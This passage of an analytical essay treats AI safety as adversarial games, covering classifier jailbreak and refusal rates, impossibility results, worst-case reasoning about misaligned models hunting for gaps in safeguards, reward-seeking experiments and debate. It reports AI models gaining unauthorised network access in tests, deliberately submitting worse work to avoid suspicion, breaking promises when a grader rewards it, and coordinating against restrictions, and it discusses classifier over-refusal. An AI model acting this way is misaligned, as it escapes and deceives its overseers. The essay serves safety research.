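*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a successor that reached this lower rate. A *probe*, a calculation on the model's internal activity that takes very little compute, screens every conversation and passes about 5.5 percent to a stronger classifier. A false alarm from the probe leads only to a second check, so the probe can be sensitive without causing many refusals. The table compares the final system with three earlier designs.

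| System | Computing cost (earlier design = 100) | Serious vulnerabilities per 1,000 attempts | Requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier design, rebuilt | 100 | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads question and answer together | 150 | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a classifier | 3.5 | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

The final system saves a great deal of computation. Anthropic puts the extra computation at about 1 percent when the system guards Claude Opus 4. The company also reports that refusals fell by 87 percent, from 0.38 to 0.05 percent of requests. But when Cunningham and colleagues rebuilt the earlier design, it refused only 0.073 percent, which makes the drop about a third. The final system also refused slightly more requests than the two designs before it.

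The evidence that the final system is harder to break is weaker than it looks in the table. Testers found one serious vulnerability in about 198,000 attempts. At the earlier design's rate, they would have found 3.7 on average, but one or none about 12 percent of the time. Human testers, like learned adversaries, can also miss the best attack. In the tests of the third system, nobody in the paid programme found a jailbreak that worked on all the target questions, but experts outside the programme did.

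### Wider margins for more capable models

Anthropic accepted many more needless refusals when it released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that Anthropic deliberately sets its cybersecurity classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless. Anthropic calls this a "safety margin", which works like a safety filter's buffer. The margin for Fable 5 was much larger than for any earlier model. After researchers at Amazon reported a way around the safeguards, Anthropic trained a new classifier that stops that method in over 99 percent of cases but flags harmless coding requests more often.

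Anthropic at first blocked almost every biology question to Fable 5 because it judged that misuse could be catastrophic. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that a retrained classifier reduced these blocks by about 85 percent in August. The new classifier still blocks virology, toxicology and molecular design, so professional biologists cannot use Fable 5 for much of their research. Anthropic chose a wider safety margin for cybersecurity in the next version, Fable 5.1, because the model is more capable. Fable 5.1's safeguards produce fewer false alarms than Fable 5's did at launch, but they still trigger more often than those of another model, Opus 5.

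The user usually still gets an answer, because a blocked request goes to a less capable Claude model, but the loss in performance can be large. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that the safeguards lowered Fable 5's score on a test of graduate-level science from 93.18 to 55.56 percent. On a test for agents, Fable 5 passed 22.8 percent of the tasks it handled itself, and the weaker model passed 17.6 percent of those diverted to it. The combined rate was 22.0 percent, which implies that the safeguards diverted about 15 percent of the tasks.

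What attackers know about safeguards also affects how many false alarms a defender must accept. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, quotes Anthropic's explanation that people can probe visible safeguards and find ways around them. Keeping visible safeguards robust therefore means more false alarms. Anthropic first hid some of its safeguards, which let it aim them more narrowly, but later apologised and made them visible. The post defends the safeguards' wide margins, arguing that the realistic alternative was to have only the weaker model, and that a user diverted 5 percent of the time is better off than one who gets the weaker model every time.

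### Why public advice helps both sides

Better classifiers can reduce needless refusals, but they cannot distinguish between two people who send the same words for different reasons. A question about the warning signs of workplace bullying may come from a worried employee or from a bully. Mattsson, Berker and colleagues (2026), in *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety*, prove that an AI, however capable, cannot always find an answer that helps only the well-meaning user.

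They consider a zero-sum game between a defender and an attacker who both know the payoffs but may be unable to calculate their best strategies. An AI with unlimited computing power gives advice. The theorem states that three conditions cannot all hold:

1. *Maximal helpfulness*: in every game, the advice enables the defender to work out her best strategy.
2. *Non-maximal harmfulness*: in at least one game, the advice does not enable the attacker to work out his.
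3. *No situational awareness*: the AI cannot tell the two apart, so both receive the same advice and everything needed to understand it.

Suppose the first and third conditions hold. The attacker receives the defender's advice, and the theorem assumes that he can calculate at least as well as she can, so he can also work out her best strategy. From it, he can tell which options she uses and which attacks do best against them. His best strategy mixes those attacks in the proportions that make the options she uses equally good for her. He can find these proportions in every game by solving linear equations, so the second condition fails.

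The game of the two passing vehicles shows the last step. The controller's best strategy is to pass left with probability 7/11. Both swerves then give the same expected clearance, so the adversary uses both. If he swerves right with probability *q*, the expected clearance is 2*q* − 2(1 − *q*) when the controller passes left and −3*q* + 4(1 − *q*) when the controller passes right. The two are equal when *q* = 6/11, which is his best strategy.

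In a large game, the hard part is finding out which options matter, and the AI's advice reveals them. The advice makes a difference only if the attacker could not have found his strategy without it. If he could have, the first two conditions conflict even when the AI gives no advice. The proof covers almost all games, excluding only those with certain ties in the payoffs.

The theorem's first condition requires full help in every game, so the theorem does not rule out advice that gives up a little helpfulness to avoid most of the harm. The attacker's knowledge hurts defenders who ignore the advice or never receive it, and those who would have profited from the attacker's mistakes. It does not hurt a defender who follows her best strategy, because that strategy guarantees her the value of the game against any opponent.

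Mattsson and colleagues chose a zero-sum game because helpfulness and harmfulness then have precise definitions, which an impossibility proof needs. They don't think most real interactions are zero-sum, but in most other games it is harder to say what counts as helping one side or harming the other.

### What knowing the user's role would change

If the AI could identify the defender, it could advise her privately, and the conflict would disappear. Mattsson and colleagues measure the benefit in a second model, where the players lack information instead of computing power. A treasure lies in one of two places with equal probability. The defender and the attacker each search one place, and they split the treasure if both find it. Without advice, each gets half on average. If the AI tells only the defender where to look, she always finds the treasure and shares it half the time, so she gets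 3/4 on average. If it tells both, they split the treasure every time, and she gets 1/2.

Public advice can still favour the defender if some facts are useful only to her. In another of their examples, the defender's choice decides the outcome in two of four equally likely situations, and the attacker's choice decides it in the other two. Revealing the situation only when the defender's choice decides the outcome raises her expected payoff from 1/2 to 3/4, while always revealing it leaves her at 1/2.

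Developers can learn something about users' roles by vetting them in advance. Anthropic offered Mythos 5, the same model as Fable 5 with fewer safeguards, only to a small group of trusted partners. An AI could also ask questions that a real victim could easily answer, or look at the user's earlier conversations. But an attacker can invent experiences or behave well for a while. The value of such evidence depends on what the AI can verify and how hard it is to imitate a defender. Collecting it may also intrude on the privacy of harmless users.

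Outside zero-sum games, even private advice to the defender can leave her worse off. Mattsson and colleagues describe a game in which the defender may guess a hidden fact or decline to guess. Without an AI, she declines, the attacker responds to this choice, and her payoff is 3. An AI that knows the fact will always tell her, because a correct guess is better for her whatever the attacker does. But the attacker expects this and changes his move, which reduces her payoff to 2, so she would be better off if the AI could commit to staying silent.

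### A safety game with the user

Mattsson and colleagues' games last one move, but a conversation can become dangerous gradually. Bajcsy and Fisac (2024) argue in *Human-AI Safety* that safety depends on where an interaction can lead. In their example, a child asks a chatbot for help with preparing food, and the chatbot suggests fetching a bowl. The child may later put a metal bowl in the microwave, so the chatbot should ask for a microwave-safe bowl at the start.

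They turn the conversation into a safety game. The state *z* is the AI's internal representation of the interaction so far, and the failure set contains the states in which the AI judges that the person may have suffered serious harm. The controller is the AI, and a *virtual adversary* chooses what the person does next. The safety value function is

*V*(*z*) = max over π of min over *h* of min over *t* of *g*(*z*ₜ),

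where π is the AI's policy, *h* the person's behaviour and *g* the margin from failure. The person is not necessarily hostile. The adversary only represents the most dangerous way in which they might plausibly behave.

A *predictive action bound* defines which human actions count as plausible, and it can depend on the conversation. It might exclude people knowingly harming themselves, or it might allow every action. Hardly any cooking advice would be safe under the widest bound, but a narrow bound could leave out users who look for jailbreaks. Bajcsy and Fisac suggest using language models to predict what people might do. This would adapt the bound to the situation, but the guarantee would depend on those predictions.

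Bajcsy and Fisac's theorem extends a safety filter's guarantee to this setting, as long as the monitor judges the fallback policy correctly and the person's behaviour stays within the bound. But the failure set contains only what the AI recognises as harm, so an insult it fails to notice does not count as a failure. Bajcsy and Fisac expect learned systems to offer only statistical assurances for the foreseeable future, which may miss rare disasters.

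### When refusing is unsafe

In *From Refusal to Recovery*, Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2025) built filters of this kind for agents, but simplified the problem by leaving out the adversary. Their predictive guardrail, ReGuard, maximises the smallest future margin, averaged over what may happen next, so it offers no worst-case guarantee. The paper mentions the minimax version only as an extension for an agent that is unsure of the true state.

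ReGuard uses a small Llama model, with 1 billion parameters, trained to estimate the safety value and choose recovery actions from text descriptions. The table gives success rates in simulation. In the first two rows, ReGuard chose every action, and in the last two it intervened only when it predicted danger.

| Test | Comparison | ReGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Steering a car past obstacles | 39.5% (GPT-5 with minimal reasoning) | 77.3% |
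| Keeping a shopping cart within $50 | 62.5% (Llama, 8 billion parameters); 87.5% (GPT-4o) | 87.5% |
| Advising a driver | 44.9% (driver alone) | 64.2% |
| Advising a driver who heeds only urgent warnings | 26.4% (driver alone) | 41.6% |

In the steering test, a controller with access to the car's exact position succeeded 85.2 percent of the time, so working from text lowered ReGuard's success rate only slightly. But ReGuard overestimated its ability to recover, detecting only 56 percent of the actions after which its recovery policy would fail. The shopping test had just eight starting carts, so 87.5 percent means seven successes. In the advice tests, another language model played the driver, and the researchers told ReGuard the correct manoeuvre. Those tests therefore measured whether ReGuard could persuade the driver, not whether it could work out the manoeuvre itself.

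Most guardrails for language models can only block an output. Pandya and colleagues point out that blocking is itself an action with consequences. If an agent refuses to steer a car that is heading for an obstacle, the refusal causes the crash. In the shopping test, an agent that stops acting lets an expensive cart go through checkout. Nguyen and Tran-Thanh assume that a refusal carries no risk, which may be reasonable for many questions to a chatbot but not for an agent already in the middle of a task.

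To test this, Pandya and colleagues compared ReGuard with LlamaGuard, a widely used guardrail, which they retrained for driving. LlamaGuard had the lowest failure rate, but only because the simulation ended whenever it refused. The car reached its goal no more often than without a guardrail. Adding a recovery policy hardly helped, because LlamaGuard had learned to recognise actions that cause a crash at the next step, and by the time it intervened, the car often had no room left to turn.

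## Worst-case assumptions about misaligned AI

A *misaligned* model, whose goals conflict with those of its developers, could itself be their opponent. If it is capable enough, it may look for weaknesses in their tests and restrictions as persistently as users seeking jailbreaks look for weaknesses in its refusals. Some AI safety researchers conclude that developers should assume the worst about everything such a model could exploit. Whether they are right depends on how well the model can search for weaknesses and what its goals are.

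### The argument from adversarial search

The argument has four premises:

1. A developer has built a capable model whose aims conflict with the developer's.
2. The model looks for failures in its safeguards, the tests, restrictions and reviews that should keep it from doing serious harm.
3. If a failure exists, the model finds it.
4. The model then exploits the failure, and doing so once is enough for a catastrophe.

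A developer who assumes a model is misaligned should ask whether any failure exists, not how rare failures are. Buck Shlegeris, who heads the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, gives the example of ten smart people who check a misaligned model's proposed actions for hidden traps. The model will probably find a harmful action that all ten miss. It doesn't help that only a tiny share of possible actions are harmful, because the model isn't choosing at random.

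A little arithmetic shows how far searching can make up for rarity. Suppose a share ε of all possible plans would get past the safeguards, and the model examines *n* plans at random. The probability that at least one of them would work is

1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ.

If one plan in a million would work, a model that examines a million random plans has a 63 percent chance of finding one, and with five million the chance is 99.3 percent. If the fraction of plans that would work, ε, is above zero, the probability approaches 1 as the number of plans examined, *n*, grows without limit, which is the third premise. Rarity still matters for any finite search, because if working plans were 1,000 times rarer, the model would have to search 1,000 times longer for the same chance of finding one.

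However, an intelligent search isn't random. A lock with four digits has 10,000 combinations, so a thief who tries them one by one needs about 5,000 attempts on average. If the lock clicks whenever a digit is right, the thief needs at most 40. A rare failure can therefore be easy to find if partial success is visible.

A misaligned model may also have to judge its plans without any feedback, if a failed attempt would expose it. Suppose one of a million possible plans would work, and the model always recognises it but also wrongly approves one in every 1,000 of the others. It then has about 1,001 candidates, and whichever it picks has about a 0.1 percent chance of working. If 100 of the million plans would work, the chance rises to about 9 percent, so the rarity of working plans matters again. But if the model wrongly approves only one plan in a million, it has about a 50 percent chance even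 when only one plan would work.

The third premise is therefore an idealisation that becomes more accurate as models get better at judging safeguards. In *The Problem*, Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025) expect AI to go far beyond human ability. They point out that within a year, Go programs went from never having won a match against even the weakest professionals to never losing one against the best. But a Go program can play millions of games and learn from every loss, which is impossible for a model that gets only one attempt.

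The fourth premise holds best for irreversible harm. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), which treats reversible threats separately, argues that for most of them a misaligned model would probably make many attempts, and that catching one would probably be enough to stop the rest. If Anthropic had an independent 20 percent chance of catching each attempt, it would miss all of 20 attempts only about 1 percent of the time. But a model that knew which attempts would go unnoticed could make only those. The argument therefore depends on the report's first claim, that the models are unlikely to have "strong covert capabilities", meaning the ability to undermine oversight deliberately without leaving evidence.

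### Training is not an opponent

Developers train a model by *gradient descent*, which repeatedly adjusts the model's internal numbers so that its outputs score better. Shlegeris mainly distinguishes a misaligned model, which may try to harm its developers, from gradient descent, which has no such aim. Some of the models that training could produce might pass every test and still be dangerous. But a model that training never produces can't search for anything, so the risk depends on how common the dangerous models are. If half of the models that training might produce are safe, the developer has a 50 percent chance of getting a safe one. Shlegeris admitted confusing the two cases until shortly before writing about them.

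The overall risk is a product of two probabilities:

P(training produces a misaligned model) × P(that model finds and exploits a failure).

Suppose the chance that a model is misaligned is 1 percent, its safeguards have ten failures, and a misaligned model is certain to find any of them. Repairing nine of the ten leaves the risk at 1 percent, while halving the chance of misalignment halves the risk. A weaker model might have only a 5 percent chance of finding each failure, and so a 40 percent chance of finding at least one of the ten. Repairing nine would then reduce the risk from 0.4 to 0.05 percent. Partial repairs therefore greatly reduce the risk from weak models but barely reduce it from strong ones.

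Training can produce a misaligned model, but it is not an adversary selecting the worst one. Hubinger and others argued in 2019 that training can end in *deceptive alignment* in more ways than it can end in robust good behaviour. A deceptively aligned model behaves well only so that it can pursue other aims later. This claim is about how common such models are, so evidence about what training usually produces can support or undermine it. A developer who simply assumes that training will produce the worst possible model is acting on the least favourable belief, and has to justify that belief.

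Training selects models that score well rather than drawing them at random, which can favour models that exploit mistakes in the scoring. A model may also aim for the high score itself rather than for what its developers intended. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) points out that such a model earns full reward if it correctly anticipates what the grader will reward, so training doesn't push it to change. Gradient descent can therefore make bad outcomes common even though it isn't optimising for them.

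A single model may also be misaligned only in rare situations. In *Does most AI x-risk come from mostly-aligned models?* (November 2026), RohanS was about 90 percent confident that current AIs try to do what their developers and users intend on the vast majority of inputs, but thought the remaining inputs could create a risk of existential catastrophe above 10 percent. Owen Cotton-Barratt replied that most of the risk comes from AIs that consistently have large-scale unintended goals. The frequency of bad inputs matters if inputs arrive by chance. A model that misbehaves on one input in a billion does so about once a day if it receives a billion inputs a day, but an attacker who chooses the inputs may need only one bad input.

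### Other reasons to assume the worst

Shlegeris lists several other reasons for worst-case thinking, and each needs a different reply to someone who calls a scenario far-fetched. If the worry is that a model is searching for harmful plans, the reply is that the plan may be very unusual, but the search selects for such plans. The sceptic then has to argue that there is no such search or that it would find nothing. If the worry is that training usually produces misaligned models, the two sides should argue about how often it does.

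Cryptographers assume the worst for a different reason, which is generality. When they design a method for private communication, they assume that someone intercepts every message. They don't think this is usually true, but a method that works under that assumption also works when fewer messages are intercepted. A researcher who assumes the worst for this reason can agree that the scenario is unlikely, so the relevant objection is that the assumption may make the problem impossible to solve.

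Another reason to assume a particular scenario is that extra work would make the most difference there. Suppose the probability of success is *p* = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), where *x* is the progress made on alignment minus the difficulty of the problem. Progress then raises *p* at the rate *p*(1 − *p*). That rate is 0.25 when success and failure are equally likely, but only about 0.01 when the chance of success is 1 or 99 percent, so the same small amount of work helps about 25 times as much in the first case. A researcher who thinks the overall risk is 10 percent should therefore work on a harder problem than they expect, while one who puts it at 90 percent should work on an easier one. Here, too, the researcher can agree that the scenario is unlikely. Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher, added that the choice should depend on what others are already working on.

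When there are many unlikely scenarios, the chance that at least one occurs can be high. For example, a terrorist is unlikely to join the people who label training data and sabotage a model. But if there are 100 independent scenarios, each with a probability of 1 percent, the probability that at least one happens is 63 percent. This particular scenario is therefore still worth preventing even though it probably won't occur, an argument that is more convincing when prevention requires few resources.

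Finally, people tend to be too optimistic about their own plans, as Ryan Greenblatt, also of Redwood Research, pointed out to Shlegeris. The evidence for this would be how similar plans turned out. That evidence can justify a higher estimate of the risk, but not assuming the worst.

Mary Phuong suggested separating the question of when to believe that things will go badly from the question of when to work on the cases where they do. The cryptographer's reason and the argument about extra work apply only to the second question. A researcher can therefore spend years on a worst case without expecting it to happen, so that work is not evidence that the worst case will happen.

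### Yudkowsky's security mindset

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, made the best-known case for worst-case thinking about AI in two 2017 dialogues. He borrowed the term "security mindset" from the security expert Bruce Schneier, who uses it for the habit of asking how someone could make a system fail.

Yudkowsky distinguishes "ordinary paranoia" from "deep security". An engineer with ordinary paranoia imagines attacks and adds a defence against each one. If thieves might steal a file of passwords, the engineer puts the file somewhere harder to reach. An engineer who wants deep security looks for a design that doesn't depend on keeping the file secret. The computer can store a *hash* of each password, the result of a calculation that is easy to do but very hard to reverse. It can then check a password by repeating the calculation, but a thief who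 takes the file still doesn't have the passwords.

The improvement is that the argument for the system's security needs one fewer assumption. Yudkowsky wants designers to be able to state such an argument briefly, because any assumption in it could be false. A long list of defences may stop every attack its designers thought of and still fail against a more inventive opponent.

In the second dialogue, the security-minded character thinks that a project without this mindset is so likely to fail that small improvements to its security are hardly worth making. This matches the end of Shlegeris's curve where extra work has little effect. Yudkowsky remains very pessimistic. *The Problem*, which he co-wrote, predicts human extinction if developers build superintelligent AI with anything like today's understanding.

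Shlegeris thinks Yudkowsky's attitude is basically right when something is optimising against the designer, but gives less weight to scenarios in which a model becomes superintelligent during training and escapes by exploiting unknown physics. A misaligned model would more probably wait until its developers connected it to the internet. The password example is unusually favourable because hashing takes almost no effort. Requiring a car to brake 200 metres from a wall on a dry day is a much greater sacrifice, and nobody has yet found an equally easy way to remove assumptions about a model's goals.

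### Christiano's method and the guarded diamond

Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center, uses worst cases mainly as a research method, which he described in 2021. A researcher proposes a way to train a model, then looks for a plausible story, even an unlikely one, in which the trained model deliberately works against its developers. If the researcher finds one, they must change the proposal and repeat the process.

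Christiano assumes the worst case for a practical reason. Nobody can yet run experiments on the most powerful future models, but a researcher can quickly reject a bad proposal by finding a story in which it fails. A method that failed in no such story would work however machine learning turned out. Cryptographers assume the worst case for essentially the same reason, which doesn't require Christiano to believe the stories.

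*Eliciting latent knowledge*, a problem Christiano set out with Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu in 2021, is an example. A model guards a diamond in a vault and predicts what the security camera will show. A thief might take the diamond and put a convincing picture of it in front of the camera. The model's internal calculations could then represent that the diamond is missing, even though the video looks normal. The developers want to train a second program, the *reporter*, to read those calculations and answer truthfully whether the diamond is still there.

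The researchers treat this problem as a game between a *builder*, who proposes a training method, and a *breaker*, who describes a case in which it fails. The builder might start by training the reporter on questions that people can check. The breaker replies that two different reporters would get all those questions right: one that translates what the predictor represents, and one that gives the answer a person watching the video would believe. Their answers differ only when the video misleads people, and in those cases people can't supply the right answer for training.

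The builder might then favour simpler reporters, hoping that translation is simpler than simulating a person. The breaker replies that the predictor may represent the world so strangely that simulating a person is simpler. Further proposals also met counterexamples, and the worst-case version of the problem remained open.

A million more training questions wouldn't help as long as both reporters answer them all correctly. But the breaker shows only that training *could* produce the wrong reporter, without estimating how often it would. Shlegeris's distinction implies that a developer deciding whether to release a model should care about that frequency. Christiano designed his method to avoid estimating it because it may change from one generation of models to the next.

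### Does the worst case leave anything to solve?

Steinhardt objects that most worst-case assumptions make the problem impossible, as a disturbance bound of 8 did for the braking car. In machine learning, "no free lunch" theorems show that no program can reliably predict cases it hasn't seen if the right answers could be anything. Steinhardt, whose doctoral thesis was about worst-case assumptions, still considers it reasonable to assume the worst about one carefully chosen part of a problem. But he expects many assumptions based on experiments to remain true far into the future, even for AI as capable as people.

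One reply is that whether a worst-case guarantee is achievable depends on the goal. An opponent who sees each prediction before choosing the outcome can make every prediction wrong. But a program can still do nearly as well as the best of several advisers if it chooses at random whom to follow and the opponent can't foresee the choice. With ten advisers and 10,000 predictions, a standard method makes on average at most about 107 more mistakes than the best adviser, whatever the opponent does. So a worst-case goal can be achievable if it doesn't require perfection. "The model never deliberately kills anyone" might be such a goal, although nobody has shown that it is. The comparison is limited, though, because the prediction guarantee allows for many mistakes and even one deliberate killing would be too many.

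Researchers at Redwood Research pursued a much smaller goal. They trained a classifier to block story continuations in which someone gets hurt, then trained it further on failures that people had found. Steinhardt had welcomed the project but predicted that the techniques then available would not achieve full robustness. In 2022, Daniel Ziegler and others reported that the extra training roughly doubled the time people needed to find a new failure, from 13 to 26 minutes with a search tool and from 20 to 44 minutes without one. The classifier did as well as before on ordinary stories. People could still find failures, so Steinhardt's prediction was right. Doubling the search time helps against an opponent with limited time, but not against the ideal searcher in the argument.

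In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) object that many safety researchers treat an AI agent that escapes control as inherently catastrophic because they assume an endless list of ways it could do harm. Kapoor and Narayanan would rather identify specific risks, such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and military AI, and defend against each. They cite recent incidents in which AI agents were far from causing serious harm and bad at hiding their tracks.

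Yudkowsky would call a list of specific defences ordinary paranoia, since a capable opponent would look for something that isn't on it. Kapoor and Narayanan can answer that real harm takes more than a clever plan, and that cyberattacks are unusual in how much an agent can do without people. The evidence about hiding traces is weaker than it looks, because an agent that hid its traces well wouldn't appear among the known incidents. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that they underestimated how quickly AI could improve at cybersecurity, which makes it risky to base a defence on what agents can't do today.

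### How capable and well informed current models are

The argument from adversarial search assumes an opponent about as powerful as the one in the Isaacs equation. Evidence from 2026 suggests that current models have each of that opponent's powers only in part.

A misaligned model's capability plays the role of the disturbance bound. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, assessed the risk from agents at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's view of Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low as of July, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the claim is true, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited rather than because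 of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that their own methods would detect the risk if it were higher.

METR thinks the system was safe because the model, the opponent in the safety game, was weak. This reason becomes weaker as models become more capable, and Anthropic lists sudden changes in capability among the limitations of its report. METR's review was fairly brief and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review's publication, but METR states that Anthropic removed nothing and that the conclusions didn't change.

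A model that can tell a test from real use has the advantage of moving second, because it sees which one the developer has chosen. Højmark and colleagues show examples of models that recognised that a conflict between grader and user was a test and sided with the user for that reason. The researchers picked these examples by hand, so they don't show how often this happens.

Unlike the adversary in the Isaacs equation, models can also have false information. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' computers during tests. Their instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the real internet.

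A deployed model can behave differently even if its weights stay the same, because it responds to its situation. It could behave well in every test but badly in one kind of task, which Anthropic calls *context-dependent* misalignment. Anthropic considers the expected harm from unknown severe cases low, but admits that some forms may be harder to find and more harmful than it expects. Separate agents can also coordinate. Kapoor and Narayanan mention OpenAI agents that used an old wiki to communicate during an evaluation, despite restrictions.

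How often people find a model misbehaving depends on where they look. Anthropic scanned about 481 million transcripts, flagged 9.2 million in a first pass for closer review, and found no cases as serious as the four it already knew about, which makes the rate about one in 120 million. But all four came from cybersecurity tests built by the same company, and in most of the other transcripts the models had no comparable opportunity. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) concerns a test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, in which Mythos 5 had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The institute had deliberately allowed internet access, and the usual cybersecurity safeguards were off. In 9 of 43 runs, or about one in five, the model went beyond the test in ways that affected real people and organisations.

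### What current models aim for

The same incidents suggest that the models were not trying to cause harm. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) blames the company's own operational security and two problems with the models, which were motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. A model like this ignores the safety margin when something blocks its task. That can be just as harmful in a particular case, but the model won't try to minimise the margin by looking for the most harmful option.

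Højmark and colleagues, at Apollo Research and OpenAI, tested models for *reward-seeking*, an aim between obedience and opposition. They define it as the degree to which a model represents its grader and acts on what it believes the grader rewards. When the grader rewards what the developers want, a reward-seeker behaves exactly like an aligned model. The researchers therefore changed the models' beliefs so that what the grader rewarded conflicted with what the developers wanted.

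Researchers trained two copies of the same model on different sets of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewards finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. In the other, the grader rewards honesty and the leadership prefers finishing the task. Both copies then faced a task in which they could succeed only by breaking an explicit promise to a supervisor. The experiment used early and late versions of OpenAI's o3 from a training run without safety training. The table shows how often the models broke the promise.

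| Version of o3 | Told that the grader rewards finishing the task | Told that the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points, so the late version depended far more on what it believed about the grader. The first set of documents hardly changed how often it broke the promise, while the second made it mostly honest. Training another model, gpt-oss-120b, to cheat on tests raised its average shift towards the grader's preference from 33 to 86 points. The o3 figures may not apply to the released o3, because the tested versions had no safety training.

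A strict opponent would have no reason of its own to keep its promise 91 percent of the time just because a grader rewards honesty. For a reward-seeker, the strict zero-sum model is too pessimistic as long as the grader rewards the right things. It may be more accurate when there is no grader, because nothing then ties the AI's behaviour to what its developers want.

A more troubling explanation for the same behaviour is *instrumental* reward-seeking, where a model seeks approval to protect some other goal, for instance by avoiding changes to itself. Højmark and colleagues distinguish this from *terminal* reward-seeking, where approval is the goal. Their test can't tell the two apart, because both kinds of model do what the grader rewards while someone is supervising them. An instrumental reward-seeker would have no reason to continue once supervision could no longer affect it. The paper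 also cites a case in which a Claude Mythos model gained access to the correct answers and deliberately submitted a worse solution, because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". The deception was small, but it required the model to think about what its supervisors would notice.

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, writes that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control. Companies report results on alignment tests, but it is hard to know whether training merely taught the models to do well on them. The known incidents fit a careless or reward-seeking model better than a strict opponent. They are much weaker evidence about whether a capable opponent is waiting, since such a model would try to look harmless.

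### Debate as a zero-sum game

Developers can also deliberately set up a zero-sum game to find failures. In *debate*, which Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018, two AI models give opposing answers to a question and take turns arguing for them. A human judge picks the winner, which gets a reward of 1, while the loser gets −1. Each model can therefore gain by exposing the other's mistakes.

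Suppose a model claims to know the total of 1,024 receipts, and the judge has time to check only one. The model must state a subtotal for each half. If the total is wrong, at least one subtotal must be wrong too, and the opponent points to it. The model then splits that half in two, and so on. After ten splits only one receipt is left, and the judge checks it and finds that the stated amount is false. An opponent that knows the receipts can therefore expose any false total, while a model that tells the truth can't lose. This applies the argument from adversarial search to dishonest answers, since the opponent can find any error that exists and the judge doesn't need to know where it is.

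Irving and colleagues used complexity theory to describe how much debate adds. A judge with limited time who reads a single argument can verify answers to problems in the class NP, where every correct answer has a short proof. The same judge, hearing two perfect debaters, can decide any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a limited amount of memory, however long it takes. Most researchers believe PSPACE is much larger than NP.

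In their first experiment, the judge was a program that had to identify a handwritten digit from a few pixels, while both debaters saw the whole image. The judge was right 88.9 percent of the time when the debaters chose the six pixels it saw, and 59.4 percent when the six were chosen at random. In 2024, Akbir Khan and others tested debates between language models, using questions about stories that the judges couldn't read. Human judges answered 88 percent of the questions correctly after a debate and 60 percent without any help. Language-model judges answered 76 percent correctly after a debate and 48 percent without help.

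The zero-sum rewards ensure only that each debater gains by persuading the judge. For honesty to win, a false claim must also be harder to defend than to refute. If the judge prefers confident speakers, for example, the best strategy is to sound confident.

Debate also assumes that the models want to win. A terminal reward-seeker would, because it values reward for its own sake. But a misaligned model with other aims might deliberately lose, or two copies of it might agree not to expose each other, since zero-sum rewards don't make the players' goals zero-sum.

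The opponent may also know that an argument is wrong but be unable to find the error. Beth Barnes and Christiano described this problem of *obfuscated arguments* in 2020. In the receipts example, the opponent always knows which half is wrong. If it had to guess at each of the ten splits, it would reach a single false receipt only once in 1,024 debates. A dishonest debater could exploit this by building an argument with so many steps that neither side knows which one fails. In 2025, Jonah Brown-Cohen and others proposed *prover-estimator debate*, in which one model breaks a claim into parts and the other estimates the probability that each part is true, without having to find the specific error. They proved that an honest model can win without much more computing power than a dishonest one, but only for arguments whose conclusion doesn't depend on tiny changes in those probabilities.
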